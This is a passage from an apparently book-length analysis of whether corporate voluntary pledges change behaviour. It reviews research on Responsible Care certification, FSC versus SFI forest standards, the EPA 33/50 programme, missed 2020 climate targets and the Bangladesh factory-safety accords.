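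Preventing accidents can also be cheaper than cutting emissions. Managers can do a lot by paying attention and by finding and correcting errors, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Large cuts in emissions usually require a company to redesign a process or buy new equipment. Responsible Care was better suited to getting managers' attention than to making them spend money. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and at quarterly regional meetings leading companies pressed the laggards to follow the codes.

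This fits the institutional view, at least where the improvement pays for itself. Like INPO's record, it is weak evidence that companies will keep an expensive promise.

### What investors believed

Responsible Care seems to have helped the industry's reputation, whatever its effect on conduct. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. They searched newspapers for accidents that had injured or killed someone, and left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated every other company's abnormal return over the next five days, which is the difference between the share's actual return and the return predicted from the stock market's movements. For example, a share that normally tracks the market would have an abnormal return of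 −1.5% if it fell by 0.5% while the market rose by 1%.

Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. Barnett and King tested whether the loss shrank because investors were forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change.

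Before Responsible Care began, accidents at companies in the trade association did more damage to the rest of the industry than accidents at non-members. After it began, that extra damage disappeared. A general change in the economy or the law would probably have affected accidents at non-members just as much, so this makes it more likely that Responsible Care contributed to the improvement.

When another company had an accident, the shares of Responsible Care members were no better protected than non-members'. The program benefited the whole industry, so every company had a reason to free-ride, but well over a hundred kept up their membership.

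Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved its emergency response centre. A city manager who had visited an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, although he still expected accidents. Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess. Investors may also have been responding to a real improvement in safety, if the accident study is right.

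The share prices are still a reason not to treat public or investor confidence as a sign that a pledge is being kept. Confidence in the industry recovered in the same years that members' plants were, on the best available estimate, polluting more than they would have outside the code.

### Compulsory certification

By the early 2000s Responsible Care was losing its purpose. An early draft of Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's (2013) paper on certification cites an estimate that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. So a company could do most of what it had promised by obeying the law. Some members were also beginning to distance themselves from the programme because it gave them nothing further to aim for once they had adopted its practices.

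In 2002 the association announced that members would have to get certificates from independent, accredited auditors. Until then the only outside check had been a voluntary peer review, introduced in 1996, which did not cover emission levels or breaches of regulations. The new system started in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete audits of their headquarters and a selection of plants, and they must renew their certificates every three years.

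Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied the effect of Responsible Care certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at member plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and used instrumental variables to correct for selection. They found no statistically detectable effect in any of their models.

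Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran a similar test on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. They found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. This result is less informative than the one for emissions because serious accidents are rare. At the rate found in the earlier accident study, the sample would contain only about 130 serious accidents, too few to reveal a modest improvement.

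The timing of the audits may also have hidden some of the benefit. Companies knew from 2002 that auditors were coming and could have improved before 2005, while others may not have had an audit until 2007. Both would make the change in 2005 look smaller than it was. But a large effect should still have appeared in the emissions figures by 2010, and none did.

### Why the audits may have failed

One likely reason is that companies faced little penalty for failing an audit. As in the free-riding example, even frequent audits do not deter violations unless a penalty follows. Members of Responsible Care needed a certificate to remain in the association, so in theory it could expel those without one, but critics doubted that it would, given its record. Barnett and King mention a report that the association's leaders later disciplined some members for lax behaviour, but give no details of the penalties.

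The scope of the audits may have mattered just as much. Auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals, checking progress and correcting problems. The standard requires progress but sets no emissions limit for plants. A plant with modest goals and good paperwork could therefore pass even if it polluted more than a plant that failed for poor records.

Audits of management systems may still be useful. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its own, cut their pollution more than uncertified plants. But ISO certification is voluntary, whereas members of Responsible Care had to accept certification or leave. The ISO plants may have had managers who wanted to use the system, or customers who would have bought less without the certificate.

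The certification studies show that adding an independent auditor to a pledge is not enough to predict better conduct. King and Lenox had suggested that codes need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. Responsible Care's auditors were outsiders, but the certificate did not require them to judge a company's results, and the association still decided any penalty. The studies cannot show whether the program needed tougher penalties, audits of actual emissions, or both.

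The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that emissions of hazardous air pollutants at its members' Responsible Care plants fell by 6% between 2017 and 2023. It gives no matching figure for non-members, so nobody can tell from this whether the programme made any difference. It also warns that changes in how it collected data in 2020 may make that year's figures hard to compare with earlier ones. The association says it "cannot, and does not, independently verify" the data it publishes, whether they come from members or from the government.

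## Rival standards and forest measurements: the Forest Stewardship Council and industry schemes

Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems, while forest auditors also inspect the land. A timber company that fails an audit can lose a label its customers ask for. Several schemes compete to certify the same kinds of forest, so researchers can compare their promises and use satellite images to see what happened to the trees.

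### How wood gets its label

Certification starts with a written standard. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has ten principles that apply worldwide. Each principle contains several criteria, and national groups write the detailed indicators that auditors check. The American standard, which took effect on 1 April 2026, is 250 pages long (FSC, 2026). Its indicators cover details such as how close to a stream a company may cut trees.

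A forest owner hires a certification body, a private firm accredited to audit against the standard. Its auditors read the owner's plans and records and visit a sample of sites. If they find a breach, they issue a "corrective action request", and an owner who leaves a serious breach uncorrected can lose the certificate. The sawmills and paper makers that buy the wood need their own "chain of custody" certificates, which require them to track certified material. If one company in the chain has no certificate, the finished product cannot carry the label.

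Auditors see only a small part of a large forest. SCS Global Services' *Sustainable Forestry Initiative Report* (2022) covers 634,831 acres of public land in Maine, which a team of two audited in three days. Suppose a company logged 200 sites and broke a rule on ten of them. Auditors who visited ten sites at random would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one breach, which is still much higher than the chance that most trade associations would detect one.

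### How the schemes began

Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, trace forest certification to the failed treaty talks at Rio. PROFOR (2013) points out that labels also offered an alternative to boycotts. A boycott of tropical timber hurt careful and careless loggers alike, and a landowner who could not sell timber might clear the forest for cattle.

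FSC's founders, who met in Toronto in 1993, distrusted industry enough to give economic interests only a quarter of the votes. FSC later split its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, and divided each chamber's votes equally between richer and poorer countries. No chamber can outvote the other two, so a timber company that wants an easier rule has to win over some environmentalists, trade unionists or indigenous groups.

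Writing rules this way is slow. The working group behind FSC's *Pacific Coast Regional Standards* (1999) started in October 1995 and took four years. It included the Collins Pine Company, Columbia Forest Products, the Rainforest Action Network and the Yakama Nation, and it asked more than 350 groups and individuals to comment on its drafts.

The American industry's answer, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), was at first much like Responsible Care. The trade association wrote the standard, and its members reported on themselves. SFI later added outside audits, which were optional at first. It also acquired its own board and label, and it separated from the association in 2007.

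In Europe the resistance came largely from families with small woodlands, who can pay more for an audit than they earn from a label. Their associations helped found what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its requirements and lets them use its label. It recognised SFI's standard in 2005, according to Wikipedia's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative*.

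### Campaigns against retailers

Few shoppers look for a certification label when buying wood, so environmental groups pressed retailers instead. In the late 1990s the Rainforest Action Network organised protests at branches of Home Depot, then the world's largest lumber retailer, over its sales of wood from old forests. In August 1999 the company said it would stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and would give preference to certified wood. Competitors made similar announcements, and retailers began asking for certificates from suppliers that had ignored environmental groups.

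A retailer's policy puts more pressure on suppliers than a shopper's preference because it can close off a large part of the market at once. *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh, 2007) found that more than half of the largest firms in eight retail and industrial sectors imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers.

A campaign's effect on forests depends on which label the retailer accepts. Suppose a strict certificate costs a landowner $6 per load of timber, an easy one costs $1, and buyers pay $4 extra per load for wood with either. The landowner gains $3 with the easy certificate and loses $2 with the strict one, so the strict scheme gets no members. If buyers instead pay $8 extra for the strict label and nothing extra for the easy one, the landowner gains $2 with the strict certificate and loses $1 with the easy one.

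Both sides have therefore worked hard to persuade buyers that the labels differ or that they don't. The Tyee (2009) reports that SFI's revenue rose from $624,890 in 2006 to more than $5.5 million in 2007, and that SFI launched a publicity campaign with billboards, full-page advertisements and trade show appearances. Fibre Box Association's *Sustainable Forestry and Certification Programs in the United States* (2023), an industry paper, says there is no consensus favouring any one programme. Dovetail Partners' *Forest Certification Update 2021* (2021) cites Dovetail's 2010 warning that forcing buyers to choose would limit what certification could do for forests. That could happen if buyers grew tired of the argument and stopped asking for certificates, but buyers who accept every label give companies no reason to choose the stricter one.

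### Did competition raise the standards?

Competition between schemes could lower standards or raise them. Producers will look for the cheapest certificate their buyers accept, which would favour a race to the bottom. But if critics can easily show that an industry scheme is weaker than FSC, the scheme may have to tighten its rules to keep those buyers, which scholars call ratcheting up.

*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares how companies and landowners in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden responded to FSC in the early years of its contest with rival schemes. Producers were easier to win over where they depended on foreign customers and where a few large companies dominated. Where landowners were numerous and organised, they were better able to set up their own schemes. The competing schemes also changed their rules to attract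 each other's supporters, which put some pressure on FSC to compromise.

Overdevest (2010) argued in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* that standards had ratcheted up as public comparisons with FSC exposed the industry schemes' shortcomings. SFI's first decade fits her argument. The industry began with self-reporting and later added outside audits and a separate governing body, which it seems unlikely to have done without a rival. However, these changes improved how SFI checks compliance with its rules and did not require foresters to cut any differently.

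Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) argue in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* that scholars disagreed about the direction of change partly because they were measuring different things. A scheme can be strict by covering many issues, by setting mandatory requirements on those issues, or by setting a demanding level, such as a wide buffer along a stream. Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the written rules of FSC's American branch and SFI on 48 environmental and social issues from 2008 to 2016.

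Both schemes covered a similar range of issues throughout and became more prescriptive, but FSC did so faster, a pattern the researchers call "upwardly divergent". FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. On endangered species, for instance, FSC told managers to survey for vulnerable species or assume they were present, while SFI asked for a programme to protect them at known sites, so a company that did not survey would have fewer sites to protect.

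The result contradicts both the simple theory that SFI would weaken FSC's standards and the simple theory that FSC would raise SFI's standards to its own level. It also fits the economists' prediction that an industry will adopt the cheap parts of a promise first.

Part of FSC's increase, however, came from a national standard, approved in 2010, that contained far more requirements than the national template before it. American forests already had detailed rules by then. While the plan was under discussion, BuildingGreen reported that certifiers were using nine regional versions. The 2010 change was probably smaller than the count suggests for a company already working under one of them. Judge-Lord and colleagues also left audits and enforcement out of their study.

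### One rule in several versions

The size of a clearcut, an area where loggers remove nearly all the trees at once, is a good test because anyone can measure it. The table shows FSC's rules for ordinary forest in Washington, Oregon and California, with SFI's rules for comparison.

| Rule | FSC Pacific Coast text, 1999 | FSC Pacific Coast rules, 2026 | SFI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of clearings | Guidance stops at 60 acres | At most 60 acres each and under 40 on average | 120 acres on average, with no limit on any one |
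| Trees left standing | Required in clearings over 2.5 acres, with more in larger ones | 10–30% in clearings over 6 acres | No fixed share |
| Young trees next door before cutting beside them | 20 or 30 feet tall | 5 feet tall and three years old | 5 feet tall or three years old |

SFI has capped the average clearcut at 120 acres since the 1990s. A company that made nine clearcuts of 100 acres and one of 300 would meet this limit exactly. Oregon law generally limits a single clearcut to 120 acres, so a company that obeys the law there will meet SFI's average without changing anything. The rule therefore has almost no depth in Oregon, in the sense that Downs and colleagues used the term for treaties.

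FSC's rule is stricter. It limits clearings on private land to 60 acres, the same general limit that federal regulations, as published in eCFR, set for Douglas-fir on national forests in the same three states. A company that lets a stand grow until its average yearly growth peaks may clear 20% more, or 72 acres, plus another 12 acres for each further decade it waits.

FSC's own requirements have not become steadily stricter, though. The 60-acre figure stayed the same for 27 years, but the clearing size at which a company must leave trees standing rose from 2.5 acres to 6. Northwest Natural Resource Group's *Guidance for FSC Management of Retention* (2019) already gives the higher figure, so that change predates the latest revision. The height that young trees must reach before a company may cut beside them fell to roughly SFI's level. The 1999 text also ruled out certifying forests managed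 as plantations, but today's standard admits them and lets their clearings on the Pacific coast average up to 100 acres.

The 1999 text was an early version, intended for two years of testing. Much of it was worded as what managers "should" do, and it left a lot to the auditor. The 2026 rules are firm requirements, and a company may find a mandatory five-foot rule harder to escape than a thirty-foot recommendation. It would therefore be too strong to say that FSC simply weakened its rules. But a researcher who counted mandatory requirements would record progress even though two of the numbers became easier to meet.

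Streamside rules changed less. In 1999 FSC asked for an inner buffer of 50 to 75 feet along important streams, within an outer buffer of about 150 feet. For streams that hold native fish or supply drinking water, it now sets minimums of 50 feet for the inner buffer and 150 feet for the outer one. FSC also used to tell managers to keep 70 to 85% of the tree canopy over the inner buffer, whereas it now asks for enough canopy to moderate water temperature. Elsewhere the widths depend on local conditions. FSC US (2018) listed seven American regions with their own minimum widths. The SFI (2022) standard commits companies to follow the forestry guidelines that states publish, known as best management practices.

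Judge-Lord and colleagues found no specific SFI policy on converting forest to other land uses, but SFI has continued to add rules, and its 2022 standard excludes converted land from certificates. A company therefore cannot sell wood from a future housing estate as certified, but it can drop the land from its certificate and build the houses. FSC prohibits converting natural forest, except on a very limited portion of a certified area where the conservation and social benefits are clear.

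### Do the differences matter in practice?

A rule in a standard may change little if companies already follow it or auditors read it loosely. *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S* found that FSC, SFI and a third scheme for small landowners had different written rules on harvest size, but similar effects on chemical use and streamside trees. The streamside finding is plausible because state guidelines already cover streams. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* describes FSC and SFI as "very similar in many regards".

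Some of the best evidence that FSC is the more demanding standard comes from its opponents. Brooks Mendell and Amanda Hamsley Lang found that FSC's rules reduce the amount of timber a landowner can cut from the same acreage, according to a report on their paper in Timberbiz, an Australian trade publication. They meant this as a criticism, and landowners who lose income have reason to complain, but a standard that cost them nothing would be unlikely to protect many trees. The reduced harvest makes an FSC certificate more informative than an SFI one for predicting a company's conduct, provided the company leaves the trees standing.

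### Satellite studies

Satellite images can show whether a certified forest is losing trees. To reduce selection bias, researchers match each certified forest with an uncertified one that has similar soil, slope, roads and past clearing. They then compare how the rate of loss changed in each group after certification.

Suppose certified forests lost 1% of their trees a year before certification and 0.7% afterwards. If the matched uncertified forests went from 1% to 0.8% over the same years, certification can account for only 0.1 points of the 0.3-point drop. If the margin of error is 0.2 points either way, the researchers cannot rule out that certification had no effect or did slight harm.

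Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) used this method for Mexico in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* Using records of certification, logging permits and deforestation for individual forest management units, they found no statistically significant effect of FSC certification on deforestation. This does not prove the effect was zero. Many of Mexico's certified forests belong to communities that live from the timber and had little reason to clear the land, so certification had little deforestation to prevent.

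Results for certification were better in Indonesia. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared certified logging concessions with matched uncertified ones between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. It had no significant effect on fires and increased the area of forest broken up by small gaps. Few Indonesian concessions had certificates at the time, so a handful of unusual companies could have influenced the estimates.

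The closest thing to a direct test of rival standards comes from Chile. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) compared FSC with CERTFOR, a scheme developed largely by industry, and with a moratorium that timber companies had negotiated with environmental groups. The main threat to Chile's native forest was conversion to plantations, which is easy to see from above. All three arrangements reduced conversion, but FSC and the moratorium, which environmental groups had helped to design, reduced it more than CERTFOR did. One would expect this result from reading the standards, but the study's statistical matching can't remove every difference between the companies that chose each scheme.

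These studies suggest that certification can reduce deforestation where companies would otherwise have cleared forest, but does little elsewhere. None of them covers the competition between FSC and SFI in the United States. There, companies usually replant after a clearcut, and a satellite image of a fresh clearcut looks much the same whether or not the company left a proper buffer for salmon.

Satellite images also don't show what happens under the trees. Zwerts, Sterck, Verweij and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, put camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them FSC-certified. The cameras recorded mammals over 100 kilograms, such as forest elephants, 2.7 times as often in the certified concessions. Logging roads let hunters into the forest, and FSC's requirement that companies control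 hunting could plausibly explain the difference. But the companies chose whether to seek certification, and the researchers had no camera records from before certification, so some of the certified concessions may have had more elephants to begin with.

### The auditor's fee

The forest owner chooses and pays the certification body. An auditor who is too strict may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and one who loses several clients may go out of business. This conflict of interest affects SFI and PEFC as much as FSC. In Maine, one person was qualified to lead audits for both SFI and FSC.

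An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how unreliable audits can be when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private firms to audit their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with 473 plants. In the control group, plants chose and paid their auditors as usual. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the control group reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

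The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the fee, the random assignment or the second team mattered most. It also involved factory emissions in Gujarat, and auditing those is very different from auditing a pine forest in Maine. But it is strong evidence that who pays the auditor can change the result, and that the problem has a practical remedy, though FSC has not adopted it for its ordinary audits.

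FSC relies on supervision. A separate accreditation company checks the certification bodies and can suspend them, and the certification bodies publish summaries of their audit reports. These safeguards give outsiders information they can check, and outsiders have found most of the big scandals. In 2017 FSC cut ties with the Austrian timber company Schweighofer after environmental groups presented evidence that the company had traded in illegal wood from Romania. In 2020 the investigative group Earthsight reported illegal logging in certified state forests in Ukraine, which supplied wood for IKEA furniture.

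These cases show that an FSC certificate is weak evidence of legality in a country where officials are corrupt and documents are easy to buy. They also show that FSC will punish a large company when someone else has done the investigating, whereas Responsible Care did not punish any member in its first decade.

### What critics say about each scheme

Critics of SFI object first to its industry funding. Forestry companies provided $3.2 million of its income in 2007, more than half the total. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group and FSC member, told Reuters Events that schemes backed by timber interests set weak standards and permit business as usual. In May 2013, ForestEthics and Greenpeace complained to the Federal Trade Commission that SFI was greenwashing, or making misleading environmental claims, according to *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade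 Commission* (2013). The complaint shows why SFI's description of itself as independent is in dispute, although it came from campaigners who favour a rival label and is not a finding.

In SFI's defense, it is now a separate charity, and FSC also depends on fees from the companies it certifies. SFI's standard has also become more detailed, with 114 indicators in the 2022 version and new objectives on climate change and fire. The Sierra Club's *The FSC US Certification Standards* (2022) considered the new version and still rated FSC higher on rules, governance and auditing.

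Some in the timber business think FSC's rules cost too much, and some in developing countries think the rules favour nations that cleared their forests long ago. The second group has a point, because FSC treats land that companies converted to plantations after 1994 more strictly than land they converted earlier, when much of the clearing in richer countries had already taken place. Any cut-off date would favour earlier clearing in a similar way, but without one a company could clear a rainforest, plant eucalyptus and apply for a label.

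Some environmental groups have also left FSC. FERN, a European forest group, resigned in 2011, and Greenpeace International let its membership lapse in 2018, complaining that the quality of certification varied too much, especially in countries where the rule of law was weak. Other groups, including WWF, stayed. Members who leave give up their votes, so each departure makes it a little easier for the rest to accept a weaker rule. But buyers trust the label partly because environmental groups belong to FSC, so threatening to leave is one of the few ways these groups can put pressure on it.

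### How much forest each scheme covers

SFI (2022) claimed more than 370 million certified acres (150 million hectares) at the end of 2021. Most of that is in Canada, where Canada in Changing Climate's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative’s Forest Management Standard 2022* counts 301 million acres. In the mid-2020s, FSC had roughly 160 million hectares worldwide and PEFC had close to 300 million, including SFI's land. The totals overlap because many owners hold both certifications. In the United States, FSC and SFI together cover about a third of commercially harvested timberland, including most corporate-owned timberland.

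Certified area is a poor measure of success, since an easier standard will usually attract more land, but it does affect how much a scheme achieves in total. A rule that saves one tree in a hundred across 150 million hectares saves as many as a rule that saves ten in a hundred across 15 million, if the forests are alike. SFI's supporters could use this argument if they had measurements showing that the scheme saves one tree in a hundred.

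FSC has at least once accepted a large loss of certified forest on principle. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it stopped companies from selling Russian and Belarusian wood under its label, and its certified area fell by about a quarter.

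## Studies of many pledges at once

The Frank Statement, INPO, Responsible Care and the forest labels are well-known cases, and scholars may have picked them because they went unusually well or badly. Other researchers have studied hundreds or thousands of less famous promises together, which gives a better idea of how a typical one turns out.

### The 33/50 programme

Researchers have probably argued more about the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme than about any other voluntary scheme. Harrison calculated that its effect was less than 11% of releases. Later researchers applied statistical models to the same public register of toxic releases and have not agreed on the programme's effect.

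The programme required little of the companies that joined. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out later, and did not have to set a numerical target. Roughly 1,300 companies made a commitment. In return, the agency offered certificates and a mention in its reports. It also told companies that taking part was "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that inspectors would not scrutinise firms more for declining or less for joining.

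*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that participants cut their toxic releases by more than non-participants, though by less than the programme's overall goal. But *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) found that in most industries participants did not lower their releases relative to other plants. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) also found little sign of an effect, mainly because participants could count cuts they had made before the programme began.

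Better methods did not consistently weaken the favourable result. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) used records of which plants had taken part, and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. The effect looked weaker when they used company-level records. Vidovic and Neha Khanna (a different Khanna) also had plant-level records, but found no significant effect in their 2011 paper.

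The raw figures in the 2011 paper help to explain the disagreement.

| Cut in releases of the target chemicals, 1991–1995 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the main sample, all publicly traded | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the agency's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants in the main sample | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All plants of participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% |

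Vidovic and Khanna's main sample had hardly any gap for a model to explain, compared with a gap of 11 to 13 percentage points in the full data. They acknowledge that the main sample may not be representative, and they also analyzed a larger one.

All 2,034 plants in Vidovic and Khanna's main sample belonged to companies that had joined, but only 126 had made commitments of their own. Vidovic and Khanna compared those 126 with the rest because a company got its publicity even if only one plant took part, so its other plants had nothing to gain by signing up. But if a company responded to its pledge by cutting releases at every plant, this comparison would show no effect. The study is therefore better evidence about a plant's own commitment than about the company's.

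The effect was evidently so small that competent researchers disagreed about whether it existed. It may also have depended on inspections, although the programme was supposed to be separate from them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) describes a group of studies, including the one by Innes and Sam, in which companies that had been inspected were more likely to join the programme and to reduce their emissions as part of it. Managers at recently inspected companies may not have been reassured by the official promise to keep the two separate.

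### Other voluntary programmes

Griffiths and colleagues, economists at the agency, also reviewed research on other American programmes.

| Programme | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Green Lights (efficient lighting) | Energy efficiency improved, but participants would have made some of the upgrades anyway |
| Climate Wise (greenhouse gases) | Participants improved at first, but the advantage disappeared after one or two years |
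| Strategic Goals | Participants did no better at first and made larger gains later |
| Sustainable Slopes (ski resorts) | No difference in the first five years |
| Climate Challenge (Department of Energy) | No larger improvement among participants, and possibly a smaller one |

A summary like this depends on which studies the reviewer includes and how much weight they give each one. A meta-analysis is more systematic because it pools the numerical results of many studies. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides published one on voluntary environmental programmes in 2008 and concluded that participants had improved no more overall than non-participants. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove any selection bias in the original studies.

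The evidence is also old. Vidovic and colleagues considered this the critical weakness of the American debate, because most of it rests on data from the 1990s and on programmes that have since closed or changed.

Griffiths and colleagues added a more recent case from Ohio, which had repeatedly ranked among the most polluted states. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and gave them a month to reply. Forty-four accepted, and nine other plants volunteered. Each chose its own five-year goal. Some promised a percentage cut, others only a change to a particular process. All 53 reported on their first year, but only 42 reported on the second.

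Plants that received an invitation then cut their air emissions significantly, whether or not they joined. They learned from the letter that the state regarded them as some of the worst polluters, and that may have mattered more than the promise. Plants chosen for high emissions in one year also tend to look better later because an unusually bad year seldom repeats, although Ohio had tried to exclude one-time releases from its list. Joining did seem to make some difference, mainly to emissions that federal air pollution law already covered, which participants cut by more than non-participants did.

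### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Companies now make climate pledges more often than almost any other kind. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34% in the much broader Russell 3000. Most of these targets are due in 2030 or later, so their outcomes are not yet known.

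Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied an earlier batch of targets that had already expired. They started with every company that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures through an annual survey. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's direct emissions or of its emissions from the energy it bought. This left 1,041 companies, which together accounted for about 5% of the world's annual emissions. Their targets called for an average cut of about 24%.

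| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

For every company that admitted missing a climate target, more than three stopped mentioning theirs. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, whose financial statements for 2020 did not mention the target due that year. The airline had by then set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

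Companies sometimes drop a target for reasons other than hiding failure. As a group, the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met theirs, and some had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But the companies whose targets disappeared were more likely to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63.2% of those with targets for total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, would have missed them. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

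Companies said much less about failure than about success. The twelve that issued press releases about the outcome had all met their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 that failed. Only 26 acknowledged the failure, and 16 of those did so in plain words such as "missed". Journalists mostly relied on what the companies told them. They covered three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had admitted, and none of the 320 disappearances.

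Jiang and colleagues also found no significant penalty for companies that missed their targets. They looked at share prices and trading volumes in the days around the news, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage and environmental scores from rating agencies. Further tests found one exception, a lower score from one agency for companies that had missed easy targets. The lack of a penalty was not explained by investors having already reacted to earlier progress reports or being forgiving because of the pandemic.

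Announcing a target, by contrast, had brought better media coverage and higher environmental scores, though no significant rise in the share price. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and lose nothing by missing it. Jiang and colleagues found that companies which set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. This could be because they had noticed how little others lost by missing targets, or because greener companies had set theirs first.

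The three companies whose failures reached the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. In about the two weeks around the coverage, Kraft Heinz shares fell 5.8% and FedEx shares 4.2% relative to their expected returns. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. The two share prices could have fallen for other reasons, but if the publicity caused the falls, investors penalized companies that had admitted failing and not those that kept quiet.

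These figures measure compliance, not the effect of the targets. A company can meet a target for purchased electricity, for example, because its supplier closes a coal plant. The companies also reported their own results. Jiang and colleagues found that those claiming success had cut their emissions more than those admitting failure, but this does not verify any individual claim. Companies with 2020 targets were also larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, so 61% probably overstates how often companies in general meet their targets.

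### Promises under inspection

Some companies make their promises directly to a regulator that can inspect them. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A company that uses the policy in effect promises the agency that it will police itself. Making that promise can take little effort, since the violations companies disclose tend to be minor and more often concern missing reports than excess emissions.

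In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to self-regulate. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators monitored them and their competitors heavily, and significantly less likely when they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

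Surveillance made plants more likely to follow through on their commitments but did not guarantee it. Plants were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. One explanation is that managers who volunteer believe in the promise, while those who sign under threat want the threat to go away. Another is that the agency threatened plants that already had more to hide. In either case, a regulator should expect less from a pledge it extracts from a reluctant company than from one a company volunteers.

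Legislators have most reason to accept a pledge in place of a law if it improves the worst companies, but poor compliers were the least likely to keep their pledges. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a different pattern in Responsible Care, where dirty plants did better under the code than clean ones. However, high emissions are often legal, so a dirty plant may not be breaking any rules.

### Factory safety in Bangladesh

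A company can also give someone outside government the power to enforce its promise. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands had sent auditors into Bangladeshi factories for years under their own voluntary codes. Within three months of the collapse, two groups of brands had each made a five-year promise to have their suppliers' factories inspected and repaired.

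| | Accord on Fire and Building Safety | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, many of them European | Fewer than 30, nearly all North American, including Walmart and Gap |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Other parties to the contract | Two global union federations | None |
| Governing body | Equal numbers from companies and unions, with a neutral chair | A board on which companies sat but unions had no equal vote |
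| If a brand broke its promise | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | Unions and workers had no contract to enforce |

The arbitration clause was the main difference. A dispute went first to the Accord's steering committee. Either side could then take it to arbitrators, and a court in the company's home country could enforce their award. Gap had objected to this legal liability before it helped found the Alliance. The Accord also required brands to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, which made it harder for a brand to demand safety improvements while pushing down the prices it paid for clothes.

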